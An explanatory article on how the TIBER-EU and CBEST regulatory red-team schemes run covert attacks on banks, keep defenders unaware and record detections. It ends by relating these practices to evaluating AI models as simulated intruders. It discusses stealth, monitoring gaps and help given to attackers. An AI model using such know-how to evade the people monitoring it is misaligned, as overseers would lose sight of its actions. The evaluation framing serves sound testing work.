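# How TIBER-EU and CBEST red team tests record whether intruders are detected, and what tests of AI intruders can borrow

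## What regulator-led red team tests are and how they run

Threat-led penetration testing (TLPT) is a simulated attack on the live computer systems of a bank or other financial firm, modelled on intelligence about real attackers. The firm hires specialists to play the intruder, and a financial authority follows the work from start to finish. The firm's defenders normally learn of the test only after the attack is over. The Bank of England has run one such scheme, CBEST, since 2014. The European Central Bank (ECB) published its counterpart, TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red Teaming), in 2018. Since January 2025, EU law has required the most important financial firms to undergo such a test, usually at least every three years.

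Each test produces a record of how far a skilled intruder got inside a working organisation and which of the intruder's steps the defenders noticed. Evaluators who study AI models as possible intruders can also use a record of what defenders noticed, and financial authorities have described in some detail how to produce one.

### Penetration tests and red team tests

In an ordinary penetration test, a specialist examines a system, such as the website where customers log in, and lists the software errors and careless settings that would let an attacker in. The preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets the technical standards for TLPT, describes such tests as useful but narrow, because they often cover one system in isolation and leave out the full course of an attack on an entire organisation.

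A red team test follows the full course of an attack. The testers exploit a flaw, move from the first machine to others, and carry on until they reach something important or somebody stops them. They may also trick an employee into giving up a password, because the test covers the firm's people and working routines as well as its software. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the test assesses how well the firm can protect itself, detect an attack and respond to it. A list of flaws would not show whether a firm that is poor at keeping intruders out is quick to catch them once they are in.

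Whether anyone notices an intruder depends on several steps. Computers keep logs, which are running records of events such as a login, a copied file or a newly started program. Detection software reads the logs and raises an alert when something looks suspicious. An analyst in the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches the firm's systems, then decides whether to close the alert, investigate it or call in the staff who handle incidents. If an intruder logs in at three in the morning with a stolen password, the machine may not log it, or it may log it but the software may not raise an alert. If there is an alert, an analyst may take the intruder for a colleague working late, or may lock the account within minutes. A penetration test of the login page would give the same result in all four cases.

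The older term "penetration testing" is still used for red team tests, which can be confusing. "Threat-led penetration testing" in EU law means a red team test, and so does the "penetration testing phase" of CBEST. The difference between the two kinds of test matters when a firm chooses testers, because the Commission wants them to have the skills for intelligence-led red team tests, "and not only penetration tests".

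### The people involved

The defenders are called the blue team. The Commission's definition covers everyone who defends the firm's systems without knowing about the test, including outside suppliers' staff where they are relevant to the test's scope. A blue team's typical tasks include those of the security operations centre (SOC) and the helpdesk, which an intruder posing as an employee might call for a new password. *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the Bank of England's guide for participating firms, refers to the firm's SOC and incident response team.

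A few people inside the firm know about the test and manage it. They are called the control team in TIBER-EU (the white team before 2025) and the control group in CBEST. Some of them must be senior enough to hear of any security incident that staff report upwards, because that is how they learn that the blue team has seen something. The firm is responsible for the test and its risks. Testers who work on live systems can crash a service or damage data, so the control team may halt the attack at any time.

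A threat intelligence provider, always an outside company, studies who might attack the firm and how, and proposes scenarios. The red team testers then carry out the attack. The Commission asks external testers for a manager with at least five years' experience, at least two more testers with two years each, and five references from earlier assignments. Some firms may use their own staff as testers if the authority agrees, but the large banks under direct ECB supervision may not. In the United Kingdom, the Bank of England accredits the companies and calls the testers' firm the penetration testing service provider. The ECB justifies its strict demands by the danger of letting inexperienced people test critical systems. These demands also largely settle the intruder's skill before the test begins.

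In a TIBER-EU test, the authority has a test manager and at least one alternate, who approve the main documents and decisions. The test manager can refuse to recognise the test if the firm breaks the rules. The Commission strongly encourages authorities to keep test managers out of the firm's supervision while its test is running. A bank in the euro area therefore deals with the test manager during the attack, and its supervisors assess the results and the repair plan at the end. In CBEST, by contrast, the regulator's team includes supervisors and uses the results to form a view of the firm's security, so a British bank shows its weaknesses directly to the people who supervise it.

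### From a British scheme to EU law

The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (the Bank's arm for supervising banks and insurers) and the Financial Conduct Authority jointly use CBEST as a supervisory tool. They select firms in the ordinary course of supervision and may also ask for a test after an incident; a firm can also request one. A firm that receives the regulators' letter has 40 working days to contact its supervisors and start. The CBEST guide is not a statute, and the Bank describes CBEST as a "guiding framework rather than a detailed prescriptive methodology", though a test must meet minimum criteria to count as a CBEST. The 2024 edition of the guide was still the current one on the Bank's website in May 2026. A lighter British scheme, STAR-FS, also dates from 2024.

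TIBER-EU began in May 2018 as a framework that national authorities could choose to adopt. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), obliges banks, insurers, investment firms and others to withstand and recover from failures of, and threats to, their information technology, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*. Some of them must undergo TLPT as part of this. The act required technical standards drafted in accordance with TIBER-EU, and the ECB revised TIBER-EU in January 2025 so that a firm following it would also satisfy DORA. DORA has applied since 17 January 2025. The Commission adopted the technical standards on 13 February 2025 and published them on 18 June, and they entered into force twenty days later.

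For a firm in the EU, DORA and the technical standards are the binding texts. TIBER-EU is guidance on how to comply, and the law prevails wherever the two differ. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (November 2025), which is for the large banks the ECB supervises directly, says that the law fixes the "what" and TIBER-EU the "how". It adds that a bank may still volunteer for a TIBER-EU test through its national authority, but that test does not count towards the compulsory one or postpone it.

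The obligation also covers firms other than banks. The Commission lists credit institutions of global or national systemic importance, central counterparties and central securities depositories (which clear and settle trades), payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion in each of the two preceding years, and the largest trading venues and insurers. An authority can excuse a listed firm if its importance and risk do not justify a test, and it can add firms that are not on the list.

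The EU's law database marks both DORA and the technical standards as in force. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to DORA as part of a wider package called the Digital Omnibus. *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2025), a copy of the act marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the proposed changes within the existing text.

### The course of a test

The firm and the authority first agree which functions to test. In TIBER-EU these are the firm's "critical or important functions", those whose disruption would seriously harm its finances, its services or its standing with the regulator. The ECB considers ten a sensible maximum. For each system in scope, the control team sets at least one flag, an agreed target that, if reached, shows the intruder could have harmed an important function. CBEST follows the same idea but uses the terms "important business services" and "compromise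 actions" instead of functions and flags.

The threat intelligence provider then proposes its scenarios. In TIBER-EU the head of the control team picks at least three, and the testers turn them into a plan for entering the systems, moving through them to the target, and leaving. During the attack the testers report to the control team and the authority, at least once a week in TIBER-EU. If they get stuck, the control team may give them a leg-up, which is access or information that lets them continue. Afterwards the testers report what they did, and the firm draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses they found.

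The table gives the durations from the ECB's framework and the Bank of England's guide, along with each scheme's name for whoever does most of the work.

| Phase | TIBER-EU | CBEST | Who does most of the work (TIBER-EU / CBEST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation (CBEST: initiation) | Up to 6 months from written notice | About 6 weeks | Control team / control group |
| Threat intelligence | 4–6 weeks | About 10 weeks | Threat intelligence provider / threat intelligence service provider |
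| Plan of attack | 2–3 weeks | Drafted during threat intelligence, finished in the testing phase | Red team testers / penetration testing service provider |
| Attack | At least 12 weeks | Testing phase of about 14 weeks, including final planning and review | Red team testers / penetration testing service provider |
| Closure | Up to 10 weeks for reports and joint exercises, then the authority's review, then up to 8 weeks for the summary and repair plan | About 4 weeks | Control team, blue team and testers / control group |
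| Oversight throughout | Test manager | Regulator | – |

The TIBER-EU and CBEST figures for testing cover different work. TIBER-EU sets a minimum of 12 weeks for the active attack alone, as do the binding standards. CBEST's 14 weeks are an estimate for a phase that also includes finishing the plan, scoring the firm's ability to detect and respond, and reviewing the results. If that phase kept to the estimate, the attack would last less than 14 weeks, perhaps less than 12. The Bank of England warns firms against treating the estimate as a limit and expects them to allow more time if the scope requires it.

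The Commission based its minimum duration on experience with TIBER-EU, so that testers would have time to go through every phase of an attack and reach the flags. This is still short compared with the campaigns of the attackers they imitate, who may spend months on preparation alone, as the ECB and the Bank of England both acknowledge. Much of the help that testers receive is meant to make up for the shorter time.

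The closure phases also look very different on paper, partly because the two schemes assign work to different phases. CBEST includes the testers' report and the scoring in the testing phase, so the last four weeks are mainly for the repair plan and a debriefing. The EU timetable for closure also includes a separate written report from the blue team and sessions in which attackers and defenders go through the attack together. A TIBER-EU test that used its full six months of preparation and the minimum period of attack could take 62 to 65 weeks, plus however long the authority needed for its review. The average CBEST takes nine to twelve months. Supervisors in both schemes remain interested after the test ends, and British regulators may follow the repairs for another six to twelve months or longer.

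### Why there is no pass or fail

The ECB says in its TIBER-EU framework that a test will not result in a "pass or fail", and the Bank of England says CBEST "is not a pass/fail test". The official reason is that tests are meant to help the firm learn. The ECB also calls tests "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments", since three scenarios over a few months cannot cover everything an attacker might try.

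A pass mark would also be hard to define. Testers may reach a flag because the defences were weak or because the control team gave them a leg-up earlier. They may miss it because the blue team caught them or because they ran out of time. A single verdict would leave out these reasons, which the firm needs to know in order to improve.

An EU firm receives an attestation, a certificate from the authority that the test followed the rules. It gives the dates, the functions in scope, the length of the attack and whether the firm used internal testers. The ECB's list of required contents doesn't include whether the blue team detected anything. A bank can therefore get its attestation even if its blue team missed the whole attack. It can also lose the attestation because someone leaked that the test was happening, however good its blue team is.

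Abolishing the pass mark has at most reduced firms' temptation to cheat, because the result can still harm them. Supervisors read the findings and can press for repairs, and in its guide for large banks the ECB calls a well-run test "an effective supervisory tool" as well as a learning experience. In CBEST, the testers also score the firm's ability to detect and respond to attacks, and the regulator receives the scores. The Bank of England evidently expects some firms to care how their results look, because it asks the companies hired for the test to report any firm that leaves vulnerable systems out of the scope, warns its SOC or pressures them to write a more favourable report.

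All of these judgements, scored or not, are about the defender. The authority checks the testers' experience in advance, the control team gives them a leg-up when they stall, and nobody marks them on how far they got. In an AI capability assessment, the evaluator measures what a model could do as an attacker, and any defences are there to help measure it. An alert in the first week reflects well on a bank's blue team, but in an assessment of a model it is evidence about the model's limits, and only if the evaluator knows how good the defenders were. A leg-up lets a bank learn about its inner defences after the outer ones have held, but giving one to a model supplies part of the ability that the evaluator set out to measure.

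## Keeping the defenders unaware of the test

A blue team that expects an attack works differently. Its managers may put their most experienced analysts on the night shift, and the analysts may investigate alerts that they would normally close. The European Commission's reason for secrecy is that security staff who knew of a test would probably be more observant than usual, which would change the outcome. If forewarned staff catch the testers, the firm learns that they can find an intruder when they are looking for one, but little about whether they would find a real intruder during normal work.

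Warning the defenders of a test mainly takes away the value of their successful detections. If they knew of the test and still missed the testers, the firm has good reason to worry, perhaps more than the result suggests. The software flaws that the testers exploited are just as real with or without a warning.

### Who may know

The main safeguard is to tell very few people. Under the European Commission's technical standards, only the control team, the firm's management body, the testers, the threat intelligence provider and the authority may know about a planned or ongoing test, and only what they need to know. Other staff may be told only for compelling reasons and if the test managers agree beforehand.

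The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) calls for a control team that is "as small as possible". But the team also needs people who understand the systems under attack and people senior enough to halt the test. The ECB recommends choosing experts with the broadest knowledge, so that the firm needs fewer of them. Lawyers or procurement staff who help with a single task get only an outline of the process and a warning about secrecy. The Bank of England says a CBEST control group usually needs only one expert for each system. Neither authority sets a maximum size.

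A typical TIBER-EU control team has a lead, a deputy, several experts and one top executive, such as the chief operating officer or the chief information security officer. The executive does little of the daily work, but the lead can bring them difficult decisions without telling anyone else about the test. If an outside supplier runs some of the systems, a few of its employees may join the team under the same duty of confidentiality.

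In TIBER-EU, the authority's test manager validates the control team and every later change to it. In CBEST, a firm needs the regulator's approval to add or remove a member. These checks should also give the authority a dated list of the people officially told about the test. The European Commission makes validation depend on whether the team is adequate for its tasks, so a test manager may have as much reason to ask for another expert as to remove a member.

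The control team must work independently of the testers, the intelligence provider and the blue team. An outside specialist may lead it, but not one currently employed by the testing company or the intelligence provider. The European Commission also bars the intelligence provider's staff who are assigned to the test from doing blue team work for the firm while the test runs. Otherwise, a company that sold a bank both threat intelligence and round-the-clock monitoring could know the date of an attack that its own analysts were supposed to detect.

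Where a firm may use its own employees as testers, the ECB requires it to confirm that they are not on an incident team and that using them adds no significant risk of discovery. These testers also know in advance what the firm can detect, an advantage an outside attacker would lack.

Everyone involved uses a code name, which in CBEST must be unrelated to the firm's name, and TIBER-EU participants communicate over secured channels. The code name mainly protects the firm against outsiders, since a stranger who found a report would not know whose weaknesses it described. It is less effective at deterring a colleague who sees an unexplained project in a manager's calendar. Members of a TIBER-EU control team should also sign a confidentiality agreement at the start. The ECB describes this partly as protection for the members, who may find it hard to do their normal jobs without raising suspicion.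 The agreement gives them a good reason not to answer when a colleague asks what they are working on.

### Watching the blue team without joining it

The control team must hide the test from the blue team and still find out what the blue team is doing. EU law requires the firm to make sure the control team hears of any detection, whether by the firm's own staff or by a supplier's. Control team members usually do not belong to the blue team, but some are senior enough to receive incident reports, so they learn of detections without asking questions that could hint at the test.

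This arrangement works only for incidents that staff report upwards. If an analyst closes an alert after two minutes, the control team will probably never hear of it. The testers are a second source, because they may notice that somebody has locked an account they were using. The European Commission has them monitor the blue team's activities and report possible detections, although it lists this duty among the clean-up procedures. Even with both sources, the control team has only a partial picture during the attack, which the blue team can complete afterwards from the logs.

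The ECB and the Bank of England both say that the chief information security officer may be told of the test, but in many firms this officer is also in charge of the defenders. An officer who knows of the test has to run the department as usual, and even an innocent request to be kept informed over the weekend could put analysts on their guard. If the officer isn't told, the control team might learn of a detection only after the firm has called the police.

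### Telling the test from a real attack

Criminals may attack a bank while a test is under way, so when an alert reaches the control team, someone has to decide quickly whether the intruder is one of the hired testers. Mistaking a criminal for a tester would let a real attack continue, while the opposite mistake could halt the test unnecessarily.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) therefore asks the testers to give the control team and the test manager a list of identifying details before they start. The list covers the testers' infrastructure (the machines and addresses they work from), domain names, emails and file hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents and used to identify the file. If an alert names a domain on the list, the control team can be fairly sure that the testers triggered it.

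An alert that matches nothing on the list is harder to interpret, because the list may be incomplete. The ECB asks for the details only "to the extent possible at this stage", and testers may set up new machines as the attack develops. The control team then has to ask the testers directly, so the two teams need a fast, secure way to communicate. The ECB would ideally have them meet daily.

The same list would ruin the test if it reached the blue team, because analysts could find the testers by searching their logs for the listed domains, without any skill in detection. A control team member can also give the testers away by accident. If one of them opens a listed domain on an office computer, the visit may appear in the firm's network logs, and an analyst who looks into it could find the testers' machines. The ECB therefore has the testers tell the control team which domains to avoid.

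### Keeping the preparations quiet

The threat intelligence provider starts work months before the end of the test, and its research could alert the defenders before the attack begins. In CBEST, the Bank of England tells the provider to avoid direct interaction with the firm as far as possible, so that the firm's security operations centre does not notice the research. Within the firm, only the control group may see the final intelligence reports until the process is over.

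The firm's own intelligence analysts are a harder case. They know which attacks the firm has already suffered, and the ECB thinks that cooperating with them can save time and deepen the analysis. But they are also likely to work closely with the defenders, so involving them could reveal the test. The ECB asks the control team lead to take "appropriate measures" to protect the test before any contact with the analysts, but leaves the lead to decide which ones.

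CBEST also includes formal assessments of the firm's threat intelligence function and of its ability to detect and respond to attacks. For the second assessment, the testers' firm interviews the SOC and the incident response team. Staff could easily guess from outsiders' sudden interest in their work that a test was under way, so the Bank of England delays both assessments until the attack is over. The intelligence assessment is formally part of the earlier intelligence phase, but the Bank postpones it specifically to avoid drawing attention to the test.

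### Penalties and reporting duties

A firm that improperly tells its blue team about a TIBER-EU test may not receive an attestation. The test manager can invalidate a test if its secrecy is compromised or if a participant compromises the test through gross negligence. According to the ECB, the manager should warn the control team lead as soon as the attestation is at risk, in case the firm can still fix the problem. A firm may finish an invalidated test for its own benefit, but authorities in other countries will not recognise it.

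This penalty gives the control team a reason to keep quiet about a leak, such as an analyst overhearing a conversation about the test in the eighth week. The team is the most likely to discover a leak, and it works for the firm that would lose the attestation. The ECB's wording allows leniency, since the authority "may" withhold the attestation, but a firm cannot know beforehand how the authority will decide.

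CBEST relies more on reporting. The control group must tell the regulator immediately if it knows or suspects that secrecy has been compromised. Secrecy is not among the Bank of England's minimum criteria for a test to count as a CBEST, so a British firm may have less to lose by admitting a leak, although it would still be admitting it to its own supervisor.

The hired companies must report a narrowed scope as well as tip-offs. Narrowing the scope can make the firm look just as good as a tip-off would, because the intruder never reaches the places where the defenders would do badly. The firm must also report any provider that manipulates the process, and it reports this to CREST, the industry body that handles accreditation. A provider may hesitate to report a paying client, but it also has its accreditation to protect.

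### How secrecy fails

The ECB and the Bank of England describe leaks as risks to manage, but their guidance does not include figures on how often leaks happen. Readers therefore mostly have to infer what a leak would look like in the records.

Hiring the testers could reveal the test early. A firm being tested under CBEST invites bids, interviews companies and signs contracts, and the Bank of England points firms to an online register of approved providers. An employee who saw one of those names on an invoice could guess that a test was planned. In TIBER-EU, procurement may begin even before the official notification, so employees could find out more than six months before the attack.

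Such a leak would leave no direct trace in the testers' log. The firm might find evidence of it in its own records, for example that somebody in the SOC had opened the contract. Otherwise it would have to look for a change in the defenders' habits before the testers' first move, such as extra night shifts or a sudden effort to clear old alerts. It would need figures from ordinary months for comparison, and the European Commission does not require the test reports to include them.

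Insiders can also give the test away by behaving oddly. The ECB estimates that during the attack phase, which lasts about three months, the control team lead will spend 10 to 30 hours a week on the test, and each of the other members 8 to 16. They have other jobs and cannot explain why they are busy. They may also have to arrange an account or a laptop for the testers as a leg-up, and the ECB wants them ready to do so "without raising alarm". If the testers find a critical flaw, the control team may have it fixed during the test, and the staff who repair it may wonder who discovered it.

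In these cases the defenders' first alert may be about something the control team did. An analyst might query a new account with no business purpose, or a visit to a strange domain. When the firm checks the alert against the testers' log, it will find no matching attack step, or only a leg-up granted the same day. Noticing the account may be good work, but the firm should not record it as detecting the testers' break-in.

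A blue team may also guess that a test is under way without any leak. Staff at a large bank can know that the law requires a test about every three years, and they may suspect one when an intruder is skilled but unusually careful not to break anything. Suspicion could make them more vigilant, as the Commission fears, or less vigilant, because an analyst who thinks an alert is part of a drill may not call in the incident team. The test would then make the firm's response look worse than it is.

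The best evidence that staff guessed they were being tested would be what they wrote at the time, such as a comment in an incident ticket or a message asking a manager whether this was the annual exercise. Interviews are weaker evidence, because after the firm has announced the test, people may sincerely believe that they suspected it all along. In the EU, the blue team's report must list the attack actions it detected and the matching log entries, but the European Commission does not require the report to state whether or when anyone suspected a test.

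### Recording who knew

STAR-FS, the lighter British scheme, has a form for recording who knew of the test. In the optional assessment set out in the Bank of England's *STAR-FS Detection & Response Assessment Guide* (2024), the testing company records the name and position of everyone who knew, and the date each person learned of it. It also records whether any detail reached the monitoring or incident response team and, if so, why. For each intrusion that the tested firm discovered, the testers note when it did so and whether it did so through its security processes, a non-security sign such as unusual use of computing resources, or a tip from the testers.

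The dates let readers use part of a test even if a defender found out about it. If an analyst learned of the test in the ninth week, the detections from the first eight weeks still come from an unsuspecting team, and readers can treat the later ones with more caution. Without dates, they would have to doubt all the detections. The form depends on the firm's honesty, and it could easily miss an analyst who worked out that a test was under way and told nobody.

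None of the EU's required documents, including the testers' report, the blue team's report and the summary for the authority, has to list who knew about the test. The attestation has also become less specific. In the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Template* (2020), now out of date, the firm declared that, "to the best of our knowledge", the test had taken place without the blue team's foreknowledge, and the authority confirmed that the blue team had not been told. In the templates in the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025), the authority confirms only that the test met the requirements. These include secrecy, so the assurance is now implied. But a foreign authority that relies on the attestation cannot tell from it whether the test stayed secret until the last day or whether the test manager decided to overlook a small leak.

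## Planning the intruder's behaviour and the help it may receive

Even when a test stays secret, its result depends on the kind of intruder the testers play. Defenders who would miss a patient spy might quickly catch a hurried thief. Before the attack, the firm, the testers and the authority therefore agree in writing whom the testers will imitate, what they will try to reach, which methods they may use and what help they can get if they become stuck. Readers of the results need this information to know what kind of intruder the defenders detected or missed.

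### From threat intelligence to scenarios

The threat intelligence provider studies both the target and its likely attackers. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025), research on the target covers whatever an outsider could find out about the firm, such as leaked passwords, vulnerable software, employees' social media posts and web addresses that people could mistake for the firm's own. If the provider wants more active probing of the firm's systems, it has to ask the testers, who need approval from the control team and the test manager.

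The provider also ranks possible attackers by their intent and ability to harm the firm. It explains why each would target a particular function and why it left other attackers out. The ECB's invented example is a state-backed group that disabled a payment processor in a neighbouring country for two weeks and now has orders to find a way into European payment institutions. To work out the group's likely methods, the provider uses MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of known attack techniques. The catalogue gives each technique a standard name, which should later make it easier to match a tester's action with a defender's alert.

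The provider uses this research to write a longlist of scenarios, generally at least six, that together cover every function in scope. The head of the control team picks three or more of them. One must involve a loss of availability (a service stops working), one a loss of integrity (somebody alters data) and one a loss of confidentiality (somebody sees information they shouldn't). For example, a bank might face an extortionist who could shut down its payment system, a thief who changes payment instructions and a spy who copies customers' files. Each scenario runs from the first attempt to get in to the harm at the target.

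The control team chooses the scenarios after considering the provider's recommendation, the test manager's comments and the testers' opinion of what is feasible. The ECB also lets it consider which scenarios earlier tests used and how much help the testers would need. This gives the firm some room to pick scenarios in which it expects to do well, although the test manager can object and the three kinds of harm are compulsory. The scenarios don't have to cover every function in scope, so the final report may show no problems with a function because nobody attacked it.

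One of the chosen scenarios may be a "scenario X", which does not have to follow any known attacker. The testers can use it to try methods that they expect in the future but that nobody has seen yet. The ECB suggests this for cases where the blue team would easily discover the usual methods. The firm can select a scenario X at the start, or convert an ordinary scenario during the attack if the test manager, the control team and the testers agree. Missing a new method is a less serious failure for a blue team than missing one from the public catalogue, so readers should judge the results of a scenario X separately.

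In CBEST, the threat intelligence provider must always consider attacks by malicious insiders and attacks through suppliers. The Bank of England says these scenarios let a firm test the controls inside its network, where defences may be less concentrated than at the perimeter. The control group and the testers agree in advance which account and access rights the pretend insider will have. They should consider using a real user profile and a live device, partly to reduce the risk that the SOC will notice something artificial.

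Some attacks are too dangerous to carry out in full, so CBEST testers may go only as far as the point from which they could launch a destructive attack. The test therefore shows whether the blue team noticed the approach, but not how it would have handled the attack itself.

### Targets, methods and timetable

The testers turn the scenarios into a test plan, which the control team and the test manager must approve. For each scenario, the plan names the attacker, its goals, the systems under attack and the flags, and describes the expected path to the flags. The control team sets the flags when it decides the scope of the test. The intelligence provider and the testers later refine them, and the ECB allows changes even during the attack.

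The plan also lists permitted and forbidden methods, including ethical limits on tricking employees and measures to protect people's privacy. These limits can make the testers weaker than the criminals they imitate. *Leg-ups in TIBER testing*, a guide by the security company mnemonic, which carries out these tests, mentions real attackers who used COVID-19 as a pretext, which testers could not ethically do. If employees ignore the testers' milder emails, the bank cannot conclude that they would also ignore a crueller one.

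The timetable must divide each scenario into at least three phases: getting in, moving through the systems to the target, and getting out. It also includes meetings, milestones and any point where one scenario depends on another or on outside help. The control team can use the timetable to warn the testers about awkward dates, such as the days when the bank is preparing its quarterly accounts and allows no changes to certain systems.

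A CBEST plan is more detailed. For each step, the testers write down what must be in place beforehand, their goal, and what result would count as success. They also specify what help they might request, when, and under what conditions. Defining success in advance makes it harder to describe a failed step as a partial success. It also provides a clear baseline for the defenders' results, because everyone knows what the step was supposed to achieve.

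### The order of the scenarios

Some attacks are more likely to attract attention than others. The ECB calls this the "noise" of a scenario and tells testers to consider the risk of detection when deciding the order of scenarios, but it does not say which should go first.

There is a good case for running the quiet scenario first. If the testers begin with a noisy attack and the blue team notices, analysts may search the network for weeks, block some connections and treat every odd login as suspicious. Testers who then imitate a quiet spy would face defenders already on guard, much as if somebody had leaked the test. If the quiet scenario comes first, the testers can at least observe how the blue team handles it on an ordinary working day. But if it overruns, the noisy scenario may get too little time.

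The testers can also run scenarios in parallel, which saves time but may mix up the results, because an analyst who investigates a noisy attack could find a quiet one by chance. The ECB requires scenarios to be independent, but this only covers how the testers plan them. The same analysts watch for all of them and remember what they saw in earlier ones. To compare detection across scenarios, a reader needs to know when each one began and what the blue team had already noticed by then.

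### Keeping the testers' skill steady

Testers may fail to get past a bank's defences because the defences are good or because the testers are poor. Financial authorities try to rule out the second explanation by setting minimum qualifications for testers. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) requires each person to have a minimum number of years of experience, and the three core members of the team to have taken part in at least five earlier assignments between them. Testers should aim to be good enough to imitate a state-backed attacker. They should also know the technology they will face, so a bank that runs mostly on mainframes needs testers who have worked with mainframes.

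Certificates are a weak guide to skill, and the ECB does not recommend any particular one. It points out that some exams are entirely multiple choice, while others make candidates carry out technical tasks in a laboratory. Some certificates never expire. If nobody supervises the exam, a colleague can help, and the answers to some exams are easy to find online. The ECB therefore tells firms to talk to the testers to find out what they know. The Bank of England relies more on certificates. The testing company must employ people who have passed exams that CREST developed with the regulators, and these people sign off all major activities in a test.

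Testers may now find it easier to obtain the references they have to provide. An older version of the TIBER-EU rules, reproduced online under the title *red team providers*, required five references from intelligence-led red team tests. The current wording also mentions penetration tests, which are usually narrower. In exceptional circumstances, a firm may hire testers who don't meet all the requirements if it takes measures to reduce the risk and the test manager does not object.

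These rules set a minimum level of skill, but two qualified teams may still differ a great deal. Testers do not have to complete a common exercise, so nobody can say how much better one team is than another. The ECB also wants testers to match the firm's level of defence. This is sensible if the aim is to teach each firm something, but a well-defended bank may then face a more determined attack than a poorly defended one, so their results are hard to compare.

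Comparisons over time have a similar problem. The ECB strongly recommends that firms hire a new provider for every test, because newcomers bring fresh ideas. If a blue team catches more of the attack than it did three years earlier, it may have improved, or the new testers may be worse at avoiding detection.

### What the plan leaves open

Neither the ECB nor the Bank of England sets a numerical level of stealth, so the plan does not have to state, for example, how many alerts the intruder may cause or how long it must remain unnoticed. The testers decide during the test how careful to be. Two teams could follow the same plan at different speeds and give the blue team very different chances of noticing them.

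The testers may also be quieter than the attackers they imitate. Mnemonic points out that real criminals sometimes accept being discovered, as in a ransomware attack, where they lock the victim's files and demand money. But testers have to avoid revealing the whole test. A blue team that misses testers imitating a noisy gang might therefore still have caught the real gang.

Nobody measures the attack's stealth in advance, so the testers have to describe it afterwards. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) suggests that the final report include the stealth techniques the testers used in each part of the attack and their opinion of whether the firm's detection was adequate. These descriptions help a bank understand its own test, but they cannot be used to rank two tests by difficulty.

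The methods are flexible too. The ECB wants testers to prepare alternatives and, if these fail, to invent new ones that are not in the plan. A test in which the attacker gave up at the first obstacle would not be very realistic. But the control team and the test manager must approve any change to the plan, and the ECB does not define when improvisation becomes a change. Using a different permitted method to reach the same machine is presumably improvisation, while choosing a new target would need approval. The testers must list all deviations in their final report, so readers can at least see where the attack differed from the agreed plan.

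The testers should also report how sophisticated an attacker would have needed to be. The ECB gives the example of a test that imitates a state-backed attacker when a moderately skilled hacker with existing tools could have succeeded. The bank is then more exposed than the original plan suggested, because far more people could carry out the attack.

This judgement is easiest when the testers used simple tools. If they used advanced methods throughout and nobody noticed, they can only estimate whether the blue team would have noticed something cruder. They could try simple methods first, but they would risk being discovered early. The ECB includes the statement about sophistication among the points that testers should cover but not in its list of required contents, so some reports may treat it briefly.

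### What a leg-up is and why testers need one

Even skilled testers may be unable to complete the plan, in which case they can ask the control team for help, called a leg-up. The ECB's definition requires that the testers cannot advance on their own and that there is no reasonable alternative. A lack of time or resources can be enough to meet these conditions.

The main argument for leg-ups is that testers work under limits that real attackers don't have. mnemonic estimates that an advanced attacker spends six months to two years on an operation, while testers have four to six weeks for each scenario. Testers also have smaller budgets, must obey the law and may not put the bank's systems at undue risk. A leg-up gives them something that a real attacker, who doesn't have these limits, could have obtained.

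The ECB also allows a leg-up when the testers are stuck because the firm "has been successful in protecting itself". In that case the firm has passed that part of the test, and the leg-up takes the testers past a defence that worked. When the testers have only run out of time, nobody knows whether they would have got through. The final report should record the reason for each leg-up, or the firm may get no credit for keeping the testers out.

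### Agreeing, preparing and logging the help

Both the control team and the test manager must approve a leg-up. The testers should propose likely leg-ups in the test plan, stating what each one consists of, who has to grant it, by what deadline and how they will request it. If a deadline passes before the testers reach the milestone, the control team should be ready to help. The testers may also request a leg-up that nobody foresaw, but it needs the same approvals.

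Advance preparation matters because ordinary requests take time and can attract attention. According to mnemonic, user accounts and login tokens can take weeks to arrange. The company advises control teams to follow the normal procedure for new accounts, give the accounts realistic names, avoid linking them to employees known to work on security tests, and have hardware sent to a neutral address. If a bank starts arranging a laptop only when the testers ask for it, the testers could lose a large part of a six-week scenario.

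The ECB says little about which leg-up to choose. Its framework refers readers to the ECB's guidance for control teams, but that document doesn't mention leg-ups. Elsewhere, the ECB rules out two kinds of help. The control team should not give the testers direct access to a flag, because they would then skip the part of the attack that the flag was supposed to test. It also should not switch off security controls, because the blue team would then be defending a weaker bank than the real one.

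mnemonic has filled the gap with its own rules. It divides leg-ups into information, assistance and access, and recommends trying them in that order, so that the testers get the smallest amount of help that will let them continue. Its examples from a recent TIBER test show how the choice affects what the defenders can notice.

In one scenario, the testers needed to know where a little-known application was running. They searched the network themselves before the control team gave them the addresses. mnemonic considers the search essential because it gave the blue team a fair chance to detect it.

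In another scenario, the testers controlled a server that certain administrators used from time to time, but they could not wait for one of them to log in. The control team asked an administrator with the same access rights to log in, rather than handing over a password, so the testers still had to take over that access themselves. In doing so, they left traces that a real intruder would have left and that the blue team could have found.

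In the third example, the testers received the most help. They had spent weeks trying to break in through a few servers connected to the internet, and a smaller leg-up had failed, so they asked the control team to give them access by installing a program on one of the servers. The authority agreed because the attackers the testers were imitating often got in this way. mnemonic admits that this is about as far as it would go. The company sells such tests and has an interest in finishing them, but its preference for small leg-ups makes its own work harder.

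The testers must log every leg-up and list it in their final report. In mnemonic's template, each leg-up has a code, a description, a reason and a condition that the testers must meet before they can use it, such as one week of searching without success. The template also shows whether the authority has approved the leg-up and whether the testers have received it. The testers may not reuse a leg-up from one scenario in another, even if they need the same help again. Otherwise, a password they were given in the first scenario could make a success in the third look unaided.

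CBEST calls this help "de-chaining" because it breaks the chain of attack steps. If progress is slow, the testers and the firm can discuss moving on to the next phase. The regulator should agree, and the testers note the de-chaining in their report. It is one of the few exceptions to the rule that a CBEST test must cover the systems behind a service from end to end.

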